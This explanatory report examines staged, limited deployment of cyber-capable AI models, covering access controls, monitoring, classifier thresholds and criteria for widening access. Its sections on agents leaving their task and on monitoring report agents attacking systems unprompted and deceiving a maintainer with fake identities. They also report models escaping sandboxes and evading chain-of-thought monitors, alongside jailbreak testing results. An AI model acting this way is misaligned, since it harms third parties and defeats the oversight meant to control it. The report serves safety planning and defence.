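By default, OpenAI accepts API requests for GPT-6 Cyber only from approved networks (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model built to keep vulnerability research*). The server rejects any request whose network address isn't on the customer's list, so someone who steals an API key also needs a way into the customer's network.

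The check takes little computing and runs on every request, but it identifies the user's network rather than the user. It won't stop an employee who misuses the model at work or an intruder who controls an office computer. It also doesn't reliably show which country a user is in, because staff abroad often connect through their employer's network.

### The unauthorised access to Mythos Preview

A handful of people in a private online forum gained unapproved access to Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most restricted model, on the day it was announced and used it regularly afterwards, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor.

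The gap was therefore in a supplier's environment. Someone could exploit it without any Glasswing partner breaking a promise or anyone tricking the model. However carefully Anthropic chose the fifty or so organisations in the programme, its choice did not cover everyone who could reach the model.

The case became public because the group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web. Fortune relayed that the group still had access when Bloomberg reported the case, two weeks after the launch, which suggests that Anthropic either had not noticed the access or had not yet managed to block it.

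Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". It had no evidence that the activity had spread beyond that environment or affected its core systems. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that a person familiar with the matter had told Bloomberg the group had not used the model for cybersecurity purposes. This is reassuring if true, but it comes from one unnamed source, and a spy with the same access would not have demonstrated it to a journalist.

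A developer should count a supplier's staff as users if they can reach the model, and apply the same login and network rules to them. It also needs records of what users do, so that it can notice unfamiliar users on its own.

### Monitoring and the 30-day rule

A classifier that checks one request at a time will miss some kinds of misuse. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get past the safeguards. Espionage and extortion campaigns may also be visible only across many requests, each of which could pass for normal work.

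OpenAI has tested its protections against this kind of gradual escalation. In a lab, it and the industrial security firm Dragos ran a series of requests that progressed from exploring a network to extracting sensitive data and operating devices without permission, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). Defenders routinely explore networks, so a monitor has to evaluate later requests in light of the earlier ones.

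This conflicts with zero data retention, under which the developer discards a customer's prompts and answers after processing them. Banks, law firms and hospitals often want it because they hold information that few outsiders may see. From 9 June, Anthropic required 30 days of retention for Mythos-class models, including the public Fable models, on every platform that offered them. The research firm Forrester warned clients in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) that the rule overrode existing zero-retention agreements and that customers could not opt out.

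Customers could limit data retention by continuing to use older Claude models under their old terms or, on Anthropic's own platform, by turning on retention for only one workspace. Anthropic's staff can't read retained conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in cases such as an automated flag for potential harm, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. Anthropic then deletes the data, but its *Covered Models* describes 30 days as a minimum, and the company keeps records longer during a safety investigation or when the law requires it.

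The rule creates a security risk as well as a privacy risk. A month of prompts from a penetration-testing firm could describe unrepaired flaws in its clients' systems, which makes the archive worth stealing. Keeping prompts for longer would help a monitor connect the parts of a slow campaign, but it would also make the archive larger.

In August, OpenAI offered an alternative called Private Safety Processing. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), the system looks for patterns of misuse across related interactions and sends OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal, while maintaining zero retention for the customer. OpenAI was still testing it with early customers.

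Anthropic changed its rule less than three months after introducing it. It kept 30-day retention as the default but added an alternative called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, designed with more than 100 customers. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* attributed the change to pressure from business customers, though its headline overstates what changed. Customers who choose the alternative can store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems search a rolling window of that data for serious misuse and stolen logins, and send any alerts to the customer. Nobody at Anthropic has to read anything, but the customer now has to staff the alert queue, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* pointed out.

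Alerting the customer should work well against a stolen login, since the customer is the victim and wants to know. It works much less well if the customer is misusing the model, because the alert then goes to the people responsible and tells them they have been detected. Anthropic did not say in its announcement what would happen if a customer ignored an alert. In OpenAI's design, the developer gets the signal but not the conversation, so it may struggle to tell an attack from a false alarm.

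Help Net Security reported that Anthropic's system was still in private beta in November, with customers including Salesforce and Stripe. Until the system is ready, Anthropic lets eligible members of the Cyber Verification Program keep zero retention for Mythos 5.2 if they already had it. For those customers, Anthropic goes without the stored record it called necessary in June, even though Mythos 5.2 has fewer blocks than Fable. They are also among its most carefully vetted customers, so the exception is defensible, but a fixed end date would make it safer.

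### When the agent leaves its task

Vetting, contracts and network checks are all designed on the assumption that the danger comes from a person. But in July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face although nobody had told them to. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, recorded milder cases the same summer. Its researchers gave agents a hacking exercise on simulated networks. According to OpenAI, the instructions listed the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems they were not.

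Digital Trends' *AI agents are already breaking the rules in cyber tests* reports that the institute's researchers recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs, each of which was one attempt by an agent at a task. Two of the actions involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved models from another laboratory. In the worst sequence, an agent invented fake identities to persuade an open-source maintainer to approve malicious code. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, so the figures don't describe a normal deployment. It found no evidence of real-world harm.

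OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the targets that a researcher has authorised. To test this, OpenAI built ExploitGym Honeypot, which gives the model a hard task and access to other services that are deliberately left poorly protected. Attacking any of these counts as a violation. Riley reported that, without additional safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber committed violations in 0.07% of graded runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. With the instructions that OpenAI uses in deployment, GPT-6 Cyber had no recorded violations.

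To test Mythos 5.2, Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed environment meant to keep the model away from other systems. The model could solve most of the scenarios only by escaping. It used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them. The rate was 39% for Mythos 5, 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 3.3% for Opus 5.5, Help Net Security reported.

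Both developers have apparently made large improvements in a few months. But each wrote and ran its own test, so comparing 0.07% with 3.1% doesn't show whose model is safer. A model can still honestly finish a task it finds hard, while in most of Anthropic's scenarios the only honest result was to fail.

### From a test rate to a daily number

At a rate of 0.07%, 10,000 runs a day would include about seven violations, compared with about 551 at the older model's rate. A team that makes 100 runs at the 0.07% rate would have a 7% chance of at least one violation.

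The result of zero does not show that the true rate is zero. If a test shows no failures in *n* independent runs, the true rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% level of confidence. OpenAI must have made at least about 1,300 runs without the instructions, because a single failure in fewer runs would round to more than 0.07%. If it also made only 1,300 runs with the instructions, though it may well have made many more, the true rate could be as high as 0.23%, or 23 violations a day. To be confident of no more than one violation a day, it would need about 30,000 runs without a failure.

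All of this assumes that the model behaves in real work as it does in the test, but there are reasons to think it could behave better or worse. Developers fill these tests with temptations, and most ordinary tasks contain fewer. A scan of one's own code, for example, rarely has an easy target next to it, so the rate in real work could be much lower.

However, a model may recognise the test. Compared with earlier Claude models, Mythos 5.2 more often expressed suspicion that it was being evaluated, and Anthropic acknowledged that this makes the model's behaviour in real settings harder to predict. GPT-6 Cyber may also have had practice at this kind of test. Its training included a simulation of the July incident, according to a CyberScoop report relayed in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026). Riley noted that the honeypot test draws on the same incident,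 so the model could have learned to avoid that type of trap without learning to respect bounds in general.

Results also depend heavily on the setup. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reported honeypot results of 48.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol without production safeguards and 0.0% for Astra. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI built on Sol, later scored 5.51% on a test with the same name. The difference from Sol may be due to Cyber's extra training or to changes in the test, since OpenAI updated some of its alignment evaluations in September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautioned that a lack of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

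A developer should therefore plan for some violations and try to catch them. OpenAI monitors all external use in which Astra operates tools, which it says takes significant compute. It based this monitoring on an internal system whose alerts go to people who can stop the work. But Astra is better than Sol at controlling its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. In most of those tests, the testers told Astra to hide, so the results show its abilities rather than its usual behavior.

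A firewall doesn't depend on the model's reasoning. A customer knows which machines it has permission to test, so it can block connections to all others. OpenAI also recommends sandboxes, reviews of the agent's actions and human oversight for high-risk work. But in OpenAI's controlled tests, agents using GPT-6 Cyber and other models escaped isolated virtual environments and ran code on the host computers. The firewall and its logs should therefore be on a separate machine that the agent can't access.

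### A model monitoring annex

Northmoor could attach the following annex to its scope statement for Tern 4. With 15 organisations, up to 20 users in each and ten runs per user per day, it would have to watch up to 3,000 runs a day. Even at a violation rate of 0.07%, it should expect about two violations a day at full use, so the annex has to provide for people as well as software. The numbers are again placeholders.

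| Bound | How Northmoor checks it | Who responds |
|---|---|---|
| Named users only | Users log in with a physical security key. Each employer confirms its list of users every month. | The duty officer closes unconfirmed accounts the same day. |
| No access through suppliers | Northmoor lists every contractor who can reach Tern 4 and applies the same login and network rules to them. | Priya Raman approves each addition to the list. |
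| Employer's network only | The server rejects requests from other addresses. Exceptions expire after seven days. | The duty officer investigates repeated rejections within an hour. |
| Own software only | Users register their code and test machines before the first run. A reviewer compares 50 runs a week with the register. | The duty officer pauses any account whose work doesn't match. |
| No resale or work for clients | Each organisation uses a reserved workspace. Software flags sudden changes in volume or working hours. | The organisation explains the change within one working day, or the duty officer pauses its access. |
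| Agent stays within its task | A firewall outside the sandbox blocks and logs connections to unregistered machines. | The firewall stops the run, and a person examines it before anyone restarts it. |
| Limited use of records | Northmoor keeps prompts, answers and agent actions for 30 days. Two named reviewers may open flagged records, and a log records each time they do. | Helen Osei inspects the log every month. |

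## Deciding when to widen access

Once a limited deployment runs smoothly, rejected applicants and the developer's own sales staff will press for more places. Before agreeing, the developer should ask whether its safeguards are adequate for the new users, whether the head start has achieved its purpose or run out, and whether experience so far justifies admitting more users.

How much each answer matters depends on how the developer widens access. A developer that admits fifty more vetted firms to an unrestricted model relies mainly on its vetting. If it sells a restricted version to the public, it relies almost entirely on its classifiers and monitoring, because it will know very little about most of its customers. Anthropic widened access in both ways within a week in June.

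### How cautious a classifier should be

Some harmless requests look as dangerous as harmful ones, so wherever a developer sets its classifier's threshold, the classifier will block some harmless requests and miss some harmful ones. As an invented example, suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 to 100 by how dangerous it looks, and a million harmless requests and 100 harmful ones arrive every day. If the developer blocks scores above 80, it might block 1,000 harmless requests and miss ten harmful ones. If it blocks scores above 50, it might block 40,000 harmless requests and miss two harmful ones. The lower threshold would catch eight more harmful requests a day but block 39,000 more harmless ones.

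Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this extra band of blocked requests a "safety margin". The margin also helps against jailbreaks, because a trick that gets slightly past the block will often unlock only a request in the margin, such as a routine bug search. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a larger margin than any earlier model because it wanted to make the model's other abilities widely available, though it expected the extra blocking to frustrate users.

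In July Anthropic explained how it sorts cybersecurity requests:

- **Prohibited use** includes ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, and the theft of data. Anthropic wants Fable's classifiers to block all of it, although defenders sometimes use a few of the same techniques.
- **High-risk dual use** includes penetration testing, exploit development and the search for flaws that other widely available models would miss. Anthropic blocks this work until it has better ways to limit it to people it knows are legitimate.
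- **Low-risk dual use** includes scanning publicly reachable systems and finding flaws that other tools can already find. Anthropic allows many of these requests but blocks a large fraction as part of the margin.
- **Benign use** includes debugging, installing patches and analysing logs. Anthropic wants to allow it, so any block is probably a mistake.

A developer can shrink its safety margin by allowing more low-risk requests without giving anyone an exploit. It can't allow penetration testing in the same way, because legitimate and criminal testers make the same requests, so it has to widen access to that work by vetting users.

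A developer has to measure both kinds of mistake to choose a sensible margin. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that Fable's classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts at ExploitBench, an exploit-writing test that covers 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 component. They took an average of 27 turns, which suggests a classifier may need to process part of a long task before it detects an attack.

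Real attackers also try to avoid detection. Anthropic's automated attacker, which could rewind and retry for up to 400 turns, got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short hacking tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 with its default safeguards. Human experts made more progress on realistic attacks. Trajectory Labs, an outside testing firm, got a version of Opus 4.8 with safeguards very similar to Fable 5's to exploit a Firefox flaw, though it needed five days to adapt its method to the launch version. The UK AI Security Institute found a jailbreak for single questions within hours. After about two more days, it sometimes got Fable through several steps of an attack, but not reliably through a whole one.

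Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. They held up fairly well against anyone who wanted a complete attack, but poorly against an expert who wanted answers to separate questions.

### Fable's falling block rate

When Fable 5 launched on 9 June, its safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic. At 10 million sessions a day, that could still mean nearly 500,000 interrupted sessions. The rate also varied widely between users. Anthropic had blocked almost all biology queries, so a biologist got little from Fable that Opus 4.8 didn't already offer, while a novelist might never have seen a block.

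Anthropic chose to launch with broad blocks and narrow them later instead of waiting for a more precise classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives Anthropic's estimate that waiting would have delayed general release by weeks or months. This order is reasonable because the mistakes that broad blocks cause, such as refusing to explain a blood test, can be put right later, unlike help with a biological weapon.

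Anthropic narrowed its blocks over several months, but it first broadened the cybersecurity blocks when it retrained a classifier after the government's June order. On 7 August, it cut fallbacks on biology requests by about 85%. With Fable 5.1 in September, some users could expect roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). For Fable 5.2 in November, the overall cut was about 55%, which Help Net Security broke down into about 60% for cybersecurity and 40% for biology.

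These figures show that blocks fell, but multiplying them wouldn't give a reliable total reduction because they measure different things. Anthropic counted sessions at launch, fallbacks in August and interventions per session in September, and the September figure applied only to some users. Two cuts of 60%, for example, don't necessarily leave 16% of the original cybersecurity blocks. Axios also gave 85% for biology in September, which may be the August improvement reported again.

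A lower block rate doesn't by itself show that a classifier has improved. In the invented example above, the developer could cut its blocks by 97.5% by moving the line from 50 to 80, but it would miss five times as many harmful requests. It could instead train the classifier to tell similar requests apart, which reduces one kind of mistake without increasing the other.

Anthropic took the harder route in August, at least in part. It rewrote the rules the biology classifier learns from, spelled out harmless uses in detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. It then checked that the classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. The announcement gives a figure for the reduction in blocks but not for the catch rate, so readers can't judge the trade-off. A developer that wants credit for better safeguards should publish both figures from the same test.

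Counting blocks also understates what users lose. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) noted that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. The two are the same model, and Anthropic attributed the gap to cyber safeguards, although the tasks did not involve cybersecurity. paddo added that every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests ran on the fallback model. A developer should therefore test the fallback model as carefully as the main one.

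### When safeguards are ready

On 2 June Anthropic wrote that general release would need highly robust safeguards that it had "yet to develop". A week later it launched Fable 5 and called its safeguards robust enough. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted the change, but compared the launch with Anthropic's position in April, when the company considered no existing safeguards sufficient.

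In the month before launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of people working on the problem. Still, it must have known on 2 June roughly what it would launch on 9 June. The most likely explanation is that it relaxed one of its requirements. In the earlier post it said that safeguards had to be both strong and precise, but it launched with safeguards it considered strong and admitted were imprecise.

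That may well have been the right decision. But Anthropic had never stated how strong or precise the safeguards had to be, so nobody outside the company could tell whether they had met its standard or Anthropic had changed it.

### How long the head start lasts

A head start can end because defenders have used it or because attackers have caught up. Using it depends on repairs, and in June defenders were finding flaws much faster than they could patch them. A company can only estimate when attackers will catch up, because that depends on other developers.

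Anthropic had a lead in the spring. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview scored 69% of the available points, compared with 40% for Opus 4.8 and 34% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On 2 June Anthropic forecast that many other companies would have models in the same class within 6 to 12 months (December 2026 to June 2027). It warned that those companies could release them without safeguards against misuse.

The first strong rival arrived sooner: OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity on 1 September, three months after the forecast. Google restricted Gemini 4 Argon to cyber defenders at the end of that month. But two companies are still fewer than "many", and both limited access at first. They reduced Anthropic's commercial lead but may not have helped criminals much.

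Models with published weights matter more for attackers because anyone can run them and remove their safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that leading open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks. At that lag, they would have matched Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April, between early August and early November, before Anthropic's forecast window opened.

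There are reasons to think it took longer. Anthropic had found that Mythos Preview improved on its predecessors by more than the earlier trend would predict, and matching such a large jump may take longer than the typical lag. A model can also match another on short test problems and still fail at a long attack. Anthropic's own comparison in June is weak evidence too, because the task was too easy to show that the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 was close to Mythos. Kimi could identify the flaws and reproduce the one exploit that had led to the government's order against Fable 5, but so could Opus 4.8, and even Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model, could reproduce the exploit.

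A developer deciding in December whether to widen access should probably assume that the head start on abilities from April is over or nearly over, though newer models such as Mythos 5.2 may still have one. It should estimate the head start separately for each capability, because a single date for the whole programme will soon be wrong.

When a head start runs out, the case for admitting more defenders becomes much stronger, because the restriction now keeps out hospitals and small firms but not the attackers they face. The case for relaxing blocks on the public version also becomes somewhat stronger. Anthropic already applies this idea to vulnerabilities. It tries to stop Fable from finding flaws that other public models can't find, but is more willing to allow searches for flaws those models can find.

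This standard can only loosen. If every developer treats its rivals' public models as the baseline, the least careful company sets the standard for all of them. A developer can partly avoid this by counting only capabilities that attackers can obtain. Astra's advanced cyber abilities, for example, shouldn't count while OpenAI reserves them for vetted users.

### What a clean record is worth

After *n* independent uses without an incident, the true incident rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95% confidence, by the statistical rule of three. The same limit applies to GPT-6 Cyber's clean test. A month without an incident therefore does not by itself show that adding users would be safe.

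The derivation is short. If each session has a chance *p* of causing an incident, then the chance that all *n* sessions go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of *p* at which so clean a record would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Suppose 200 vetted organisations each run 50 sessions a day for 30 days. After 300,000 sessions without an incident, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 100,000. If the developer then opens the model to the public and gets 10 million sessions a day, it could face up to about 100 incidents a day. The real number might be far lower, even zero, but the trial can't establish that. To lower that upper limit to one incident a day, the developer would need 30 million sessions without an incident, which would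 take the same 200 organisations more than eight years.

Even the bound of 100 a day is too low if the sessions aren't independent. If the main danger is stolen logins, 300,000 sessions from 200 organisations are closer to 200 trials, and up to 1.5% of organisations could still have a login stolen. The developer can also count only the incidents it notices, and if it notices just one in ten, the bound rises to 1,000 a day. Anthropic's record with Mythos Preview may have looked clean for the first two weeks, even though people the company had never approved were using the model regularly.

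The most serious problem is that vetted users don't represent the public. If one public session in 100,000 came from a skilled criminal, a random sample of 300,000 sessions would include about three. A vetted sample of that size should include none, because the developer chose its users to exclude criminals. The record would look the same whether or not the public version's safeguards could stop a criminal. Glasswing's partners also couldn't have tested Fable's cyber blocks, because they used models without them.

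Vetted users are a better guide to the model's own mistakes, such as an agent that strays from its task, than to how it will handle attacks. They can also show how much support customers need and whether the monitoring staff can keep up. To learn how the public version will cope with attackers, a developer has to pay people to attack it.

The rule of three applies to those tests too. In a private competition, testers made about 2,000 attempts to jailbreak Fable 5, and all failed. The chance of success per attempt could still have been as high as 0.15%, and at that rate an attacker who tried 1,000 times would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. Attackers also learn from their failures, which makes the real odds harder to calculate. Anthropic acknowledged that the testers had no API access and couldn't rewind a conversation after a block, limits that a real attacker might avoid.

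A clean record is more useful for choosing the size of the next step. If a developer's staff can investigate three incidents a day, then after *n* clean sessions it can allow up to *n* sessions a day, since *n* × 3/*n* = 3. With 300,000 clean sessions, it could grow from 10,000 sessions a day to 300,000. Ten clean days at that level would bring the total to 3.3 million and allow another large step. This method works only if the new users resemble the old ones and a few incidents are tolerable. A developer shouldn't use it when the risk is that the system will help someone with biological weapons, because a single incident could be a catastrophe.

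### The Mythos and Astra sequences

Anthropic and OpenAI both began with chosen defenders, but they widened access in different ways.

| Date (2026) | New users | What they received | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff | An early version of Mythos Preview | It had passed a 24-hour internal review |
| 7 April | About 50 organisations | Mythos Preview | Defenders should benefit first from skills that attackers could also use |
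| 2 June | About 150 more organisations | Mythos Preview, once they met security requirements | A successful attack on their code could be catastrophic |
| 9 June | The public | Fable 5 | The new safeguards were robust enough |
| 1 September (announced) | A small group of alpha testers | Astra with its full cyber abilities | They protect critical infrastructure |
| 3 September | Businesses, then paying ChatGPT users | Astra with its ordinary safeguards | OpenAI had taken extra time to make the launch safe |
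| By late November | Daybreak Red organisations and some Blue users | Astra with fewer refusals | OpenAI had promised wider access once it was confident in the model's calibration |

Anthropic widened access from fifty organisations to the public in 63 days. Much of the experience gained in that time was only indirectly relevant to the public launch, because the partners had used Mythos Preview, while Fable 5 was a newer model with different safeguards. The 150 organisations that joined on 2 June had at most a week with the earlier model before the public launch, and probably less, because each had to pass a security check first.

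Anthropic's decision to keep the unrestricted version within Glasswing was better supported. On 9 June existing users of Mythos Preview could upgrade to Mythos 5, so Anthropic gave the riskier version only to people it had already vetted. It said it planned to add partners in consultation with the US government.

Some stages were meant to manage demand rather than safety. Anthropic planned to include Fable 5 in its subscription plans until 22 June and then charge extra for it, because it expected high demand and wasn't sure it had enough computing capacity. A developer should say which of its limits are for safety, because customers may otherwise assume that a limit caused by a shortage of computing capacity means the model is dangerous.

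Forlini reported that OpenAI delayed Astra's release by some weeks after the Hugging Face attack, partly because it paused its work and partly because it wanted more time for safety. The alpha testers included the US government and companies from OpenAI's trusted access programme. *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that OpenAI began a phased release two days after announcing the testers, starting with businesses. Paying ChatGPT users were to get access within days, but the staggered rollout still angered some of them.

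Unless the testers started well before the announcement, OpenAI can't have learned much from them in time for the wider launch. But it could use their experience to decide when to give Daybreak's customers Astra's cyber abilities. This is a sensible use of a small group, because Daybreak's customers are also vetted defenders and resemble the testers much more than the public does.

OpenAI's approach gave ordinary customers a new model sooner, while Anthropic's gave defenders more time with new abilities before the public got even a restricted version. Anthropic's approach is better suited to a large jump in capability, when many old flaws become easy to find. OpenAI's makes more sense once several companies have similar models, because defenders then gain less from a delay.

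### Who signs off

At Anthropic, experts on each kind of risk write up their findings and collect internal feedback. The Responsible Scaling Officer then makes the final decision on how the new model changes the company's risk assessment. OpenAI also reviews safety internally before a model moves to the next stage. At both companies, the people who decide whether a launch is safe work for the company that will profit from it.

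Written rules constrain decisions to widen access less than one might expect. Anthropic said that its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for severe risks, did not require it to restrict Mythos Preview. Under a separate compliance framework, it placed Mythos 5 in the lower of two tiers for cyber risk and added Fable's cyber blocks by choice. In both cases Anthropic was more cautious than its rules required, but it could have released either model earlier without breaking them.

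Outside testers are a partial check on launches. Anthropic gives them early versions of its models and considers their findings in its launch decisions. They can find a flaw that the developer feels it must fix, or publish an embarrassing result, but they generally can't stop a launch. The UK AI Security Institute was still attacking Fable 5's safeguards when Anthropic released it, and had told the company it was working on changes that might let it extract complete attacks. Anthropic published the interim findings in its system card but didn't wait for the final ones.

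In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, tested Fable's safeguards before and after Anthropic changed them in June. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic has since promised to give the government earlier access to important new models and to provide staff to help with the tests. This commitment is voluntary and gives officials time to test a model, but no right to approve it. The government can still order a model stopped, as it did in June, under a power separate from CAISI's testing.

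Anthropic tracks the risk that its models will speed up AI research so much that safety work can't keep pace. Its threshold is a sustained doubling of the speed of progress. Findings from METR, a research organisation that measures how well AI models work on their own, agreed with Anthropic's view that Mythos 5 was below this threshold.

Mythos 5.2 was a closer case. Around the time of its launch, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly by as much as 3. The decision was Anthropic's, and it still judged that the model had not crossed the threshold. thezvi objected in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic could no longer be confident of this. The objection has some force, because METR's range extends well above 2. But the estimate was for a later internal model, and Anthropic could reasonably argue that Mythos 5.2 contributed less.

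A developer could give outside testers more power by agreeing in writing not to launch until the testers have finished or a fixed period has passed. The developer would lose some time, and its rivals might launch first. But a short, predictable delay would be much less disruptive than withdrawing a model that customers have begun to rely on.

### Northmoor's conditions for adding users

Northmoor has 15 organisations using Tern 4, with up to 3,000 runs a day, and wants to admit 15 more. It could adopt the conditions below before the first organisation starts work. An incident here means harm to any system outside the scope, so a run that the firewall stops in time doesn't count. As before, the numbers are placeholders.

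| Matter | Northmoor's condition |
|---|---|
| Safeguards | In the latest test, the remaining blocks stopped at least 99% of harmful requests and no more than 2% of harmless ones. Northmoor publishes both figures. |
| Head start | Every two months, Northmoor runs the best open-weight model on the same tests as Tern 4. If the scores are close, Priya Raman decides within two weeks whether to admit waiting applicants, and records her reasons. |
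| Experience | Users have completed 180,000 runs without an incident. After any incident, the count starts again. |
| Size of the step | No step more than doubles the daily runs. At 6,000 runs a day, the rule of three allows for up to one incident every ten days, which the duty officers can investigate. |
| Outside test | An independent tester gets ten working days with the final safeguards. Northmoor waits for the report or the end of that period, and repairs any serious flaw first. |
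| Decision | Priya Raman signs. If she overrules the tester, she publishes the tester's advice next to her reasons. |

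## Declaring the limited phase complete

A developer can keep adding users for months without ending a limited deployment. At some point it has to say that the limited phase is over, what the phase achieved and which rules apply from then on. If it never does, customers can't tell whether their restrictions are temporary, and the developer can let promises it made at launch, such as publishing a report, lapse without openly breaking them.

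### Five endings

A limited deployment can end in five ways. The developer may meet the goal it set at the start, or the time it allowed may run out. A newer model may replace the restricted one. The developer or a rival may release to everyone what only the chosen users had. Or the developer may turn the temporary arrangement into a standing programme with no planned end.

| Ending | Who can verify it | How a developer could game it |
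|---|---|---|
| The goal is met | Anyone with the data, if the developer stated the goal as a number beforehand | Choose the measure after seeing the results, or pick one that rises however badly the work goes |
| Time runs out | Anyone with a calendar | Extend the date repeatedly, or restart the same programme under a new name |
| A newer model replaces the old one | Users, who can see which model answers them | Carry permissions over to the new model without a fresh review, and drop the promises attached to the old one |
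| General release makes it pointless | Anyone who tests the public model on the restricted tasks | Point to a public version that blocks the very work the limited deployment was for |
| It becomes a standing programme | Members, and outsiders if the developer publishes the rules | Present the new programme as proof that the old one succeeded |

An end date is the easiest of these to verify, but reaching it doesn't show that the work is done. A specific goal is far more informative. For example, an outsider with the right records can check whether maintainers have patched 90% of the serious flaws reported before 1 June, whereas a goal like "secure critical software" is too vague to check.

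The other endings let a developer move on without saying whether it met its goal. When a new model launches, customers and journalists focus on it, and few will ask what became of a target set for the old one. A developer should therefore report whether it met its original goal, however the deployment ends.

### GPT-2's four stages

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model could continue a passage of text fairly convincingly, and OpenAI worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It published the smallest of four versions and withheld the rest. Over the next 264 days it published the other three, from smallest to largest.

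| Date (2019) | Parameters | What OpenAI did at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | Withheld the larger versions and promised to discuss its strategy publicly in six months |
| May | 355 million | Began to share the two larger versions with outside researchers |
| 20 August | 774 million | Published a six-month report on what it and its partners had learned |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | Published the full model and its final findings |

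Between stages, OpenAI looked for misuse of the published versions while its partners studied the larger ones. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from different versions. On a ten-point scale, the 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. A centre on extremism at the Middlebury Institute found that people could train GPT-2 further to write extremist propaganda. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised text from the full model about 95% of the time, but considered it too inaccurate to rely on alone.

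OpenAI justified the last release mainly by saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The Cornell figures gave the release some support, because credibility rose by only 0.19 points from the third version to the fourth, after rising by 0.65 in the step before. But a developer that compares each version only with the previous one can overlook the total increase across many small steps. From the 355-million-parameter version to the full model, credibility rose by 0.84 points.

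The lack of misuse was weaker evidence than it may seem, because the public had never had the full model and OpenAI had chosen the researchers who did. OpenAI also hadn't said in advance how much misuse would make it stop, so outsiders had no threshold to judge the result against.

By November the restriction had also lost much of its purpose. In August, two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own copy of the full-sized model, which they estimated would cost about $50,000 in cloud computing to train. Other organisations had released larger language models by then. OpenAI acknowledged this and said it had kept to its plan partly to give others an example of a complete staged release.

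GPT-2's limited phase ended partly because OpenAI was satisfied with its findings and partly because others had made the restriction pointless. OpenAI documented each stage in its announcements and in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019).

### Whether Glasswing was completed

Project Glasswing became part of the Cyber Verification Program on 6 October 2026, 182 days after its launch. Anthropic had promised a public report within 90 days of the launch. It published a partial one on 22 May, after 45 days, with counts from its own scans of open-source software and some examples from partners. Mozilla, for instance, had found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Anthropic promised much more detail once users had widely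 installed the fixes.

VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities and attacks, had expected a full public account around July, but Anthropic seems not to have published one that month. Garrity (2026) reports in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that Anthropic also left its public ledger of individual findings unchanged from 22 May until about the start of September. Anthropic arguably kept its promise to report within 90 days, but outsiders waited considerably longer for most of what they wanted to know.

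The partners' totals came in October, three months after the deadline. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reported that partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Anthropic's own scans of open-source software had found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the combined total were rated high or critical.

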